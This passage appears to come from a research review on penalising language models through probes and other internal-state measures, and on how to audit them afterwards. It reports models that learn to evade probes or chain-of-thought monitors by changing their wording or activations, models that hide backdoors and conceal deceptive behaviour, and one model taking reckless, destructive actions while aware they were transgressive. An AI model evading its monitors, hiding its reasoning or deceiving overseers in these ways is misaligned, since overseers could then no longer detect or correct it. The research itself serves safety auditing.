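Wu and Tang conclude that steering did worse because training could still change the weights to get around the blocked direction. This is plausible, since any cheating that still occurred under steering earned the full reward. But the subtracted penalty did only slightly better than steering at preventing cheating, so the form of the penalty mattered a lot. With α = 2, a cheat with a reward of 3.5 and a z of 1 ends up with −1.6. With α = 1, it ends up with 0.9, which is still more than honest code gets when it compiles but fails the tests. This may be why Phi cheated 84% of the time at α = 1 and only 25% at α = 2.

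They didn't test whether the shortcut direction could still detect cheating after training with the penalty. They did find that the direction in the original models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the direction after ordinary RL and after RL with cheating, but neither kind of training penalised the direction. The most useful test would have been on the cheating that remained in the penalised models, because it may consist of cheats that the direction misses.

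In *VSPO* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use steering to train a behaviour into the weights. For each prompt, they sample responses at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward is the score for a correct answer plus a bonus proportional to the strength. If the bonus has a weight of 1, a correct answer earns 1.3 at a strength of 0.3 and 0.7 at −0.3. GRPO then updates the model without steering, so that it learns to write the higher-reward answers by itself. Preventative steering instead aims to keep the model from learning the steered trait.

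VSPO worked well on Qwen3-4B. Training the model with VSPO to give expert-level explanations on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many fields, raised its expertise score from 26 to 64 and its accuracy from 44% to 75%. GRPO with a reward for expertise reached an expertise score of 31 and an accuracy of 64%. In another experiment, VSPO raised accuracy from 24% to 64% on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer.

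VSPO's bonus depends only on the steering strength, so it doesn't directly reward a low probe score. But if a developer used VSPO to steer away from deception, an answer that was deceptive despite the steering and looked correct would still earn the bonus, and the model could learn to write more answers like it. Zhang and colleagues found that their expertise vector still steered the model at later checkpoints, but they didn't test any probes. After this training, turning off the steering no longer recovers the original model's activations, so an auditor who wants to read them needs a copy of the model saved before the training.

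## Whether learned evasion carries over to other monitors, tasks and later training

Suppose a model trained against a deception probe on coding tasks learns to deceive in ways the probe misses. A second deception probe might miss the deception too, the first probe might also fail on medical questions, and either failure might persist after further training. Each kind of carry-over needs a separate test.

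| Carry-over to | Evidence that evasion carried over | Result that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Other monitors | A probe that training never used detects less than it does in a control run without the penalty | A refitted probe works, so the concept is still readable |
| Other tasks | The model misbehaves on a new task, and a probe that used to detect this there now misses it | The model behaves well on the new task |
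| Later training | After identical further training, the old probe still does worse than in the control run | The old probe does worse right after the penalty ends |

### Other monitors

One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* expected RL to teach broader evasion than backpropagating through a probe. This is plausible, because backpropagation gives a direct way to lower one probe's score, so little else in the model has to change. RL reinforces responses that happen to score low, and whatever lowers their scores may also lower other probes' scores.

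The evidence mostly suggests that evasion through activations carries over to other probes. In a single run, Wehner and Fritz's attached penalty lowered its own probe's AUC only slightly more than that of held-out probes. Fel and colleagues' attached loss damaged old probes at most layers. Detached scores did little damage in the same study and mostly local damage in Wong and colleagues' runs.

However, Fel and colleagues tested the old probes on fixed texts, so their test couldn't detect a model evading probes by changing its wording. The commenter's prediction is more plausible for this kind of evasion, because every probe reads the same response.

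Suppose two probes each miss 100 of 1,000 cheating responses. If their misses are independent, about 10 responses get past both, so the second probe catches about 90 of the 100 that the first one misses. If 80 get past both, it catches only 20. RL against the first probe makes responses like the 100 it misses common. If 80 of those also get past the second probe, its detection rate could fall from 90% to 20% without any change in how the model represents a given text.

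A developer can measure this overlap before training, but only for wordings that the model already uses. After training, the best test is to run the evasive responses through the starting model and apply held-out probes to its activations. The lies from Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models and the early cheats from Wong and colleagues' runs would suit this test, since both got past a probe on the original model.

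Nanda worries more about regularly retraining the probe than about keeping it frozen. He expects that after training against a frozen probe, a developer could probably train a new one that works. But he argues that retraining the probe every 100 steps puts pressure on "the property of being probeable" and would eventually make new probes fail too. A commenter replied that if a model has shifted its representations in a way a new linear probe can read, it will probably do so again, so the earlier shift is no reason to expect the concept to become unreadable.

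In Fel and colleagues' small network, frequent updates eventually produced a nonlinear code, which supports Nanda. Language models haven't shown this so far. After training against a continuously updated linear probe, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes for harmfulness and got an AUC of 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. After training against 16 nonlinear probes at once, the AUCs were still 0.85 and 0.87. These figures are for the best layer in each case, so they could hide a larger loss at the trained layer. But Fel and colleagues found that refitted linear probes still worked across the layers of Mistral after 400 updates. Frontier training runs are much longer, so Nanda could still be right about those.

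Another comment compared probes to reward models, which are essentially linear probes on a network's final layer and don't seem to have harmed interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network that stays frozen while the main model trains, so this precedent doesn't cover probes on the trained model's own activations.

Which concept is penalised may also matter. Nanda guesses that training a model out of a clumsy coding habit would do little harm to auditing, while training against reward hacking might damage the detection of deception in general. Testing this would require probes for related concepts as well as the penalised one.

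*Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness et al., 2025) found that models trained to evade some monitors could also evade others they had not been trained against. That training taught evasion deliberately, whereas an ordinary penalty rewards evasion only as one of several ways to lower a score. The result shows that broad evasion is possible, but not that an ordinary penalty would produce it.

### Other tasks

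Good behaviour can carry over to new tasks. The penalty Fel and colleagues applied on Countdown also stopped cheating in chess. Libon and colleagues trained for honesty on a part of the Liars' Bench dataset that contains instructions to deceive, and honesty also improved on MASK.

Neither result shows whether evasion carries over. Fel and colleagues measured only behaviour on chess, and the penalised models peeked in at most about 2 of the 512 puzzles, far too few to estimate how often a probe misses peeking. A better test would run transcripts from the starting model, which peeked in about 150 puzzles, through the trained models to see whether the probe still detects peeking in chess.

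This test is worthwhile because the models in the attached runs behaved well on both tasks, yet the original probe was only slightly better than guessing on their Countdown transcripts. If the probe also fails on their chess transcripts, its loss of accuracy has carried over along with the good behaviour.

Evasion through wording requires a different test, using a model that still misbehaves. Some wordings would probably transfer more easily than others. A cautious opening about "initial reports", which appeared in one of Cundy and Gleave's runs, could introduce a lie on many subjects. Rewriting a test function, as Wong and colleagues' models did, is useful only in code, though those models might also learn a more general habit, such as adding a reassuring explanation. Researchers could give these models a new task in which they can lie or cheat, and check whether the old probe misses more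 misbehaviour than it did with the starting model.

### Later training

Later training changes a model even without a penalty, so researchers need to know how well probes normally work afterward. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families. Probes trained on the base models kept a similar AUC on a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned chat model, even though the concept's direction rotated by up to 35 degrees.

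How well a probe transfers also depends on which token positions it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred from base to post-trained models with little loss on the tokens of the text itself, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

A probe can keep a high AUC after the model is trained further and still be useless to an auditor at its original threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied RL that rewards verifiably correct answers and can teach a model to bluff. It used a frozen probe to predict whether a problem's answer was derivable, with scores above 0 meaning it was. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, the probe's AUC was still 0.92–0.99. But its average score on underivable problems was between +2 and +13, so at the original threshold it would have classified a typical underivable problem as derivable. Derivable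 problems scored +22 to +27, so a higher threshold would have fixed most of this.

Later training could make evasion fade or persist. Suppose the old probe has an AUC of 0.75 on the penalised model and 0.90 on a control model. If identical fine-tuning then changes these to 0.84 and 0.85, the evasion has almost disappeared, but if it changes them to 0.70 and 0.85, the evasion has lasted. The behaviour needs a separate comparison, because a suppressed concept can return when later training rewards it.

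Libon and colleagues tested whether improved behaviour survives the use of a tool that removes a model's refusal directions, which is a later change to the model but not further training. The tool raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama model, but changed it by only −0.03 to +0.07 in models trained against continuously updated probes. Those models rarely refused explicitly, so the tool had little to remove.

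#### The same refusals after different training

Models that behave alike can still differ internally because of earlier training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes. One version received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers before receiving the same safety training. Both complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests on HarmBench.

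Yang and colleagues compared the models' internal activations using a Jacobian lens, which translates an intermediate activation into a ranking of words. They took the top 20 words at four points in each response, and a language model judged which ones described a harmful goal or a means to it. In one refusal, these words included "phishing".

The models with earlier harmful training had more such words on average at every size. The difference was small, at most 0.11 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists. It was largest in the middle and later layers and varied by type of harm, reversing slightly for cyber abuse and identity-targeted abuse in the 7B model. There was no clear difference in the smallest model when measured with a simpler lens, so the result depends partly on how it is measured.

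Yang and colleagues then trained both versions on the same harmful answers. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each version complied with, averaged over three runs.

| Model and earlier training | Before | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, safety only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5B, harmful then safety | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4B, safety only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
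| 4B, harmful then safety | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7B, safety only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7B, harmful then safety | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

The models with earlier harmful training became harmful faster, most clearly at 4B, where the gap later closed. At 7B, the gap after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs. Both rounds of harmful training used the same 1,000 prompts, so these models were partly relearning answers they had already seen. A control trained first on 1,000 harmless examples would have separated the effect of the harmful content from that of extra training.

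Yang and colleagues' result shows that two models with matching refusal rates may still respond differently to later training. A study that compares penalties applied at different stages should therefore also put the models through the same later training and compare how they respond. The result isn't evidence that evasion persists, because Yang and colleagues didn't use an internal-state penalty.

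#### Concealment features at different stages

Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* compares three training stages of a Llama-3.3-70B model trained to be deceptive. The model was midtrained on documents about the biases of reward models, then trained with DPO to exploit those biases, and finally trained adversarially to resist questions about them. Hoffend measured how much more active each of four sparse autoencoder features was on responses that conceal the behaviour than on responses that admit it.

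| Feature | After midtraining | After DPO | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 53054 (appreciative deflection) | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| 6725 (standard self-description) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 57634 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

Even without a penalty on the model's activations, the features that distinguished concealment changed during training. The two deflection features began to distinguish it only after adversarial training. Feature 33404 lost about 90% of its difference between concealment and confession during DPO, so a monitor built on it after midtraining would have become much weaker. Feature 57634 was higher on average for confessions at first and for concealment at the end.

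This is one independent researcher's work on one model, and the pattern may partly reflect how Hoffend chose the features. They came from a set of 43 that an earlier analysis had found to separate concealment from confession in the deceptive model. If that analysis used the final model, it would have favoured features that appear late and missed ones that mattered only early. Hoffend also notes that the features are only correlated with concealment, that the measurements left out the prompt, and that averaging activations over each response before applying the autoencoder may have distorted the readings.

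### A matched comparison of training stages

None of these studies applies the same internal-state penalty at different training stages and then follows it with the same later training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) asserts that interpretability constraints work best while representations are forming, because pretraining shapes them from the start and fine-tuning only restructures them. Comparing stages this way could test whether that claim holds for internal-state penalties.

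The nearest template for such a study is Sam, Goyal and colleagues' *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% or after 60% of training. The data included rewritten harmful texts, examples of refusals and, in some runs, tags marking harmful content. A fourth model was trained only on safe data. All the models then received the same instruction tuning and harmless fine-tuning on maths problems.

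The best time to introduce the safety data depended on the test. With ordinary sampling, the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the data was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. After the maths fine-tuning, introducing it at about 20% worked best. When a search procedure used the tags to discard risky text, including the data from the start worked best. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text better when the safety data came earlier, especially with tags. Sam and colleagues fitted new probes to each finished model, so this doesn't show whether an old probe would have kept working.

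Sam and colleagues' design also confounds timing with amount, because models that start on safety data earlier see more of it. A model that starts at 0% of training has safety data in its mix for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% has it for only 240 billion. They point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results, though it could explain part of them.

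A study could test the effect of training stage by applying an internal-state penalty for a limited period at a different stage in each run. Olmo 3 would be a convenient model for this. One run would apply the penalty late in pretraining, once a probe can detect the concept, and others would apply it during SFT, DPO or RL. Every run would go through all the usual stages with the same data, then an identical round of harmless fine-tuning, so that even the RL run has some training after the penalty. One control run would have no penalty, and another would penalise a random direction.

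The researchers would keep the probe's concept, layer and labelled texts the same. They would have to refit its weights just before each penalty begins, using the same procedure, because a probe from pretraining may be out of date by RL. They would also need separate comparisons for attached and detached scores, or a difference in gradient access could look like an effect of timing.

Matching the dose is harder, because the same number of tokens changes the weights much more at pretraining's learning rate than at DPO's. The researchers could try several penalty strengths at each stage and compare runs in which the unwanted behaviour fell by the same amount. They would then test old, held-out and refitted probes right after training with the penalty and again at the end of all training, on fixed texts and on the models' own responses. Adding a second task would test whether learned evasion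 carries over to other tasks.

Each condition would also need several seeds, since Wong and colleagues' runs often ended differently under the same settings. This would take a lot of compute for the pretraining condition, where every run has to repeat all the later stages. Models the size of Sam and colleagues' would be a realistic starting point.

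## Which placements leave a usable signal for later audits

Without a matched comparison of training stages, developers have to decide from partial evidence where to apply a penalty and which measures to save for audits. The most cautious policy is to keep internals out of training altogether. The argument for it has four premises:

- An audit needs a measure that training hasn't optimised.
- A model's internals are the best source of such a measure.
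- Training on one internal measure also spoils related ones.
- What developers gain by training on internals doesn't make up for what auditors lose.

### Why an audit needs an untouched measure

An example by Matt MacDermott in the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* supports keeping a measure out of training. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and the developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9% of all the models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and the test is easy to get around, nearly every model passes and the chance stays at about 10%.

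A second reserved test of the same quality would raise the 50% to 90% only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The same condition applies when a developer trains on one deception probe and reserves another.

The essay accepts Nanda's point that all training optimises some proxy, and proposes using some proxies for training and reserving the rest for evaluation. It isn't obvious how many to use for training. The essay describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When the researchers trained against both monitors, the model could no longer use its reasoning to hide backdoors better without alerting the monitor that read it. Training on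 more varied proxies may make evasion harder, but it leaves fewer for the audit.

Reserved measures also become less informative as developers act on their results. MacDermott's 50% figure assumes that the developer picks each new idea without learning from how earlier models failed. If developers adjust the reward whenever a reserved probe flags a model, they gradually select for models that the probe doesn't flag. Fel and colleagues note that developers already create this kind of indirect pressure when they change rewards after seeing a model cheat.

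### How training against written reasoning can spoil it

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors can read it for signs of bad intent, so it is another measure worth reserving for audits. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks against a monitor that looked for cheating in its reasoning. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in the reasoning.

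Josh Levy, who commented on this work, pointed out that the monitor couldn't see the model's tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues left these out to study the pressure on reasoning alone, but the model could then keep the reward for cheating by no longer writing about it. Levy thinks honest solutions might have been easier to learn if the monitor had also seen the actions. A probe penalty can leave a similar gap when it covers one concept at one layer and nothing else checks what the model does.

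A developer can also train against written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The third case, Opus 4, seems to have resulted from unclear priorities about whether to avoid this kind of training.

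The exposure gives auditors less reason to trust that a model's reasoning would reveal bad intent. Future models could also inherit the problem if developers use these models' reasoning as starting data. Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its risk report, which limited the immediate harm.

The accidents may not have caused most of the damage. One contributor to the Redwood Research post guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't separate reasoning sharply from answers, so training on the answers would change the reasoning too. If this is right, a measure can deteriorate even when no reward depends on it directly.

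The larger error would have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, 100 random samples of the reward function's input will almost certainly include one. At 0.01%, the chance is about 1%. To catch rarer errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic check in which developers could change only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and see whether the reward changes. The same check would work for a reserved probe if developers replaced its scores with random numbers.

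### What system cards learn from internals

Nanda questions whether internals are useful enough to protect. In February 2026, he described their use in Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with new models, as experimental and "non-load-bearing". Internals play a larger role in later cards, especially in detecting things that a model notices but doesn't mention.

In April 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview included sections on the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and graded. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. This is hard to establish from behaviour alone, since a careless model might do the same things.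 Anthropic also found that the model's awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings.

Some of this evidence comes from natural language autoencoders. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so they don't need labelled examples of misbehaviour. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, Anthropic used them to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model's output contained no mention of it. The rate on ordinary deployment data was 4%, so results just above 5% could be noise. But the finding is more credible because the measured awareness also changed as expected when researchers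 steered it or made the tests more realistic.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Auditors therefore can't infer from the 43% how much better or worse the model would behave outside a test.

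These examples make internals look more worth protecting than they did in February. If Anthropic penalised evaluation awareness during training and the figure fell from 43% to 5%, the drop would not show whether the model had become less aware or only harder to read. The steering tests that Anthropic described in its April and June cards avoid this problem. They inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, which can show how the awareness affects behaviour and leaves the original readings intact.

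### How far the damage spreads, and whether to refit

The evidence only partly supports the claim that training on one internal measure spoils related ones. Attached penalties damaged other probes for the same concept, but new probes could still detect most of those concepts. Researchers have hardly tested probes for related concepts or other kinds of tools. Nanda hopes some of these would still work, while his critics don't want to rely on that without evidence.

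Much of this disagreement is about refitting. Fitting a new probe after training only measures the model, whereas refitting the probe during training and continuing to penalise its score also changes what the model learns.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguished three outcomes of a probe penalty. The behaviour may improve without the concept's representation moving, the representation may move to where a new probe can still read it, or it may become unreadable to any probe of that type. Nanda fears that repeatedly refitting the probe eventually makes the representation unreadable, while the commenter sees no reason why a shift that a new probe can read should make an unreadable one more likely.

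Both could be right. Suppose each round of refitting has a 1% chance of making the concept unreadable, and that the change is permanent because the penalty can no longer detect the concept. The risk per round stays at 1%, but after 150 rounds there is a 78% chance that the concept has become unreadable. Nanda's concern therefore only requires a risk per round above zero and a long training run, even if one shift doesn't make the next more dangerous.

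Nanda acknowledges that refitting also helps by letting the penalty follow a concept whose representation moves, as it did in the Waterbirds and harmfulness experiments.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the most direct test in language models. Libon and colleagues trained models against frozen probes, continuously updated probes, and probes retrained from scratch after every step. The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during the 50 steps. Even so, after the models were trained against retrained linear probes, new linear probes for harmfulness had an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama at the best layer, about the same as before training. After training against sets of 16 nonlinear probes, the AUCs were 0.84 and 0.86.

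However, some later layers became harder to read when the probes were retrained from scratch, but not when they were frozen or continuously updated. This is a small sign of the effect Nanda predicts. Fifty steps are too few to show whether the effect would grow, but in Fel and colleagues' small network, the concept eventually moved into a nonlinear code.

A developer who refits during training could watch for this by fitting a linear and a nonlinear probe that are not used in the penalty. If the nonlinear probe keeps working while the linear one gets worse, the concept is probably moving into a nonlinear code, and the developer should stop training or return to an earlier checkpoint.

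### Whether the gain is worth the loss

Nanda's main argument for the research is that some goals are easier to specify with internals. His examples are whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. But auditors also need internals most for these questions, since they may not be able to answer them from behaviour. The concepts for which training on internals could help most are therefore also the ones for which it could most damage audits.

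Losing a probe matters less when researchers can measure the behavior directly. If a penalty ruins a sycophancy probe, they can still measure how often a model gives in to a user's objections. They have no similar measure for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, so a developer has much more reason to reserve probes of evaluation awareness and deception for audits.

The critics also worry about what companies will do with a method that works. One commenter said that labs have wrongly assumed before that a useful method was harmless, because Anthropic originally optimised written reasoning and OpenAI had to write a paper to show that this causes obfuscation. Nanda thinks labs are unlikely to train frontier models on internals soon, because only a large benefit would justify the engineering work, and he sees this as a reason to do the research now. His argument is a reasonable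 case for experiments on open models, but it doesn't show that using the methods on a frontier model would be worth the risk.

### The placements compared

The table combines results from the earlier sections. The figures are AUCs unless labeled otherwise. They come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Placement | Gradients through the score? | Old probe | Refitted probes | Main form of evasion | Evidence |
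|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining penalty | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Probably changed activations | Theory and small networks |
| SFT on fixed text | Yes | 0.94, against 0.97 after ordinary SFT | 0.97 | Changed activations | Weak: one small model, one seed |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own text | Yes | 0.52–0.64, from 0.87 | 0.84–0.90 | Changed activations | Moderate: two studies of the same method |
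| DPO with pairs chosen by a probe | No | 0.98 | 0.93 | Changed wording is possible | Weak: one small model, one seed |
| DPO with a reliance penalty | Yes | 0.93, from 0.98 | 1.00 | The concept's direction moves | Weak: one seed, easy test |
| RL, attached score | Yes | Balanced accuracy 0.57, from 0.98 | Balanced accuracy 0.97–0.98 | Changed activations | Moderate: three seeds, one task |
| RL, detached score | No | Usually close to normal, but scores fell in coding runs | Balanced accuracy 0.97–0.98 in one task | Changed wording, then some changed activations | Moderate: several studies that partly disagree |
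| RL, frozen reader | No | Close to normal | Balanced accuracy 0.97–0.98 in one task | Changed wording | Moderate: few tasks |
| Steering at inference | No training | Unchanged with steering off | Not needed | None learned, but readings shift during steering | Strong for the probe, weaker for control of behaviour |

Gradient access is a better predictor than training stage of whether the old probe still works. Attached scores, which pass gradients to the model, seriously damaged the probe in both fine-tuning and RL, while detached scores usually did little damage. The main exception is Wehner and Fritz's attached penalty in SFT on fixed text, which hardly affected the probe's AUC. That penalty also did little to reduce toxicity, so it may have been too weak to change much.

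An old probe that still works isn't enough reason to choose a placement, because detached rewards still let a model find wording that the probe misses. A probe can have a high AUC on fixed texts while missing most of what the trained model writes. With attached penalties, the old probe often fails, but a newly trained one works in every language-model experiment in the table that tested one, provided that the auditor has good labels.

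### Why good labels are hard to get

To fit a new probe for a behaviour, an auditor needs labelled examples with and without it. These are easy to get when anyone can recognise the behaviour, but an auditor looking for hidden misbehaviour may not have correct labels.

Suppose a trained model writes 10,000 responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A grader catches the 20 obvious cases and labels the other 80 honest. A new probe learns from 20 deceptive examples and 9,980 supposedly honest ones, including the 80 that the auditor most wants to find. If the probe scores the 20 above everything else, its AUC on these labels is a perfect 1, but it misses 80 of the 100 deceptive responses.

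Auditors can avoid this by using texts with known labels. Libon and colleagues refitted their harmfulness probes on the same 1,500 labelled answers they had used before training. This test shows whether the model still represents harm in a text it is given, but not whether a probe would detect hidden harm in what the model writes.

The honesty results show how much a probe's performance can vary between datasets. New probes had an AUC of 0.98–0.99 on held-out examples from Liars' Bench, the dataset they were fitted on. On MASK, where models lie under pressure, similar probes had an AUC of only 0.69–0.72. Training didn't cause most of this gap, since the AUC on MASK was only 0.73 for the original model. An auditor who tested the new probe only on Liars' Bench would have been far too confident in it.

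A probe can also react to a topic instead of to misbehaviour. When asked for a bomb, the trained Llama model replied with a harmless recipe, but a newly fitted probe could still read the concept and gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

Duan's method of mapping new activations back to old ones doesn't need labels, but Duan didn't test it on a model trained with a penalty. It would probably miss anything the model learned later, because it reconstructs how the old model would have processed the text. Natural language autoencoders also don't need labels, but nobody has shown that they still work on a model trained against a probe.

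The most reliable labels come from tasks where the auditor knows the truth in advance, such as DolusChat's conversations with given facts or the coding problems with a replaceable test function. Auditors can build new tasks like these and label the results without recognising deception from the writing.

### An audit that fits the evidence

An audit has to begin before training, because some of what it needs can't be recovered afterwards.

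1. **Reserve several measures.** Developers should keep out of training some probes for the penalised concept, probes for related concepts, and at least one different kind of tool, such as a natural language autoencoder. They should check that these tools make different mistakes, and that neither the reward nor the loss uses their scores.

2. **Save the model just before the penalty.** This checkpoint provides the frozen reader and the original activations. Developers should also record each probe's scores and alarm threshold on a fixed set of labelled texts.

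3. **Train a control without the penalty.** It should receive the same data and number of updates, so that auditors can account for ordinary drift.

4. **Test behaviour first.** Auditors should use new tasks with known answers, including some that offer a chance to cheat, and grade the results without the probe. They should also compare behaviour with evaluation awareness steered up and down, since a model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

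5. **Run the old and reserved probes on the fixed texts.** Auditors should report the detection rate at the original threshold as well as the AUC.

6. **Run newly found misbehaviour through both models.** Comparing the reserved probes' scores on the saved and trained models shows whether misbehaviour gets past them through its wording or through changed activations.

7. **Refit linear and nonlinear probes.** Auditors should fit them at several layers and test them on cases from a different task. If only the nonlinear probe works, an ordinary linear monitor isn't safe to deploy at that layer.

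8. **Repeat the tests on the released model.** Later training can change both the behaviour and the probes' accuracy.

If the audit finds a problem, the developer will want to fix it and test again. Each time they use a reserved measure to guide a fix, that measure becomes less independent. They should therefore keep at least one probe and one set of tasks for the final check, preferably with a separate team that reports only whether the model passed.
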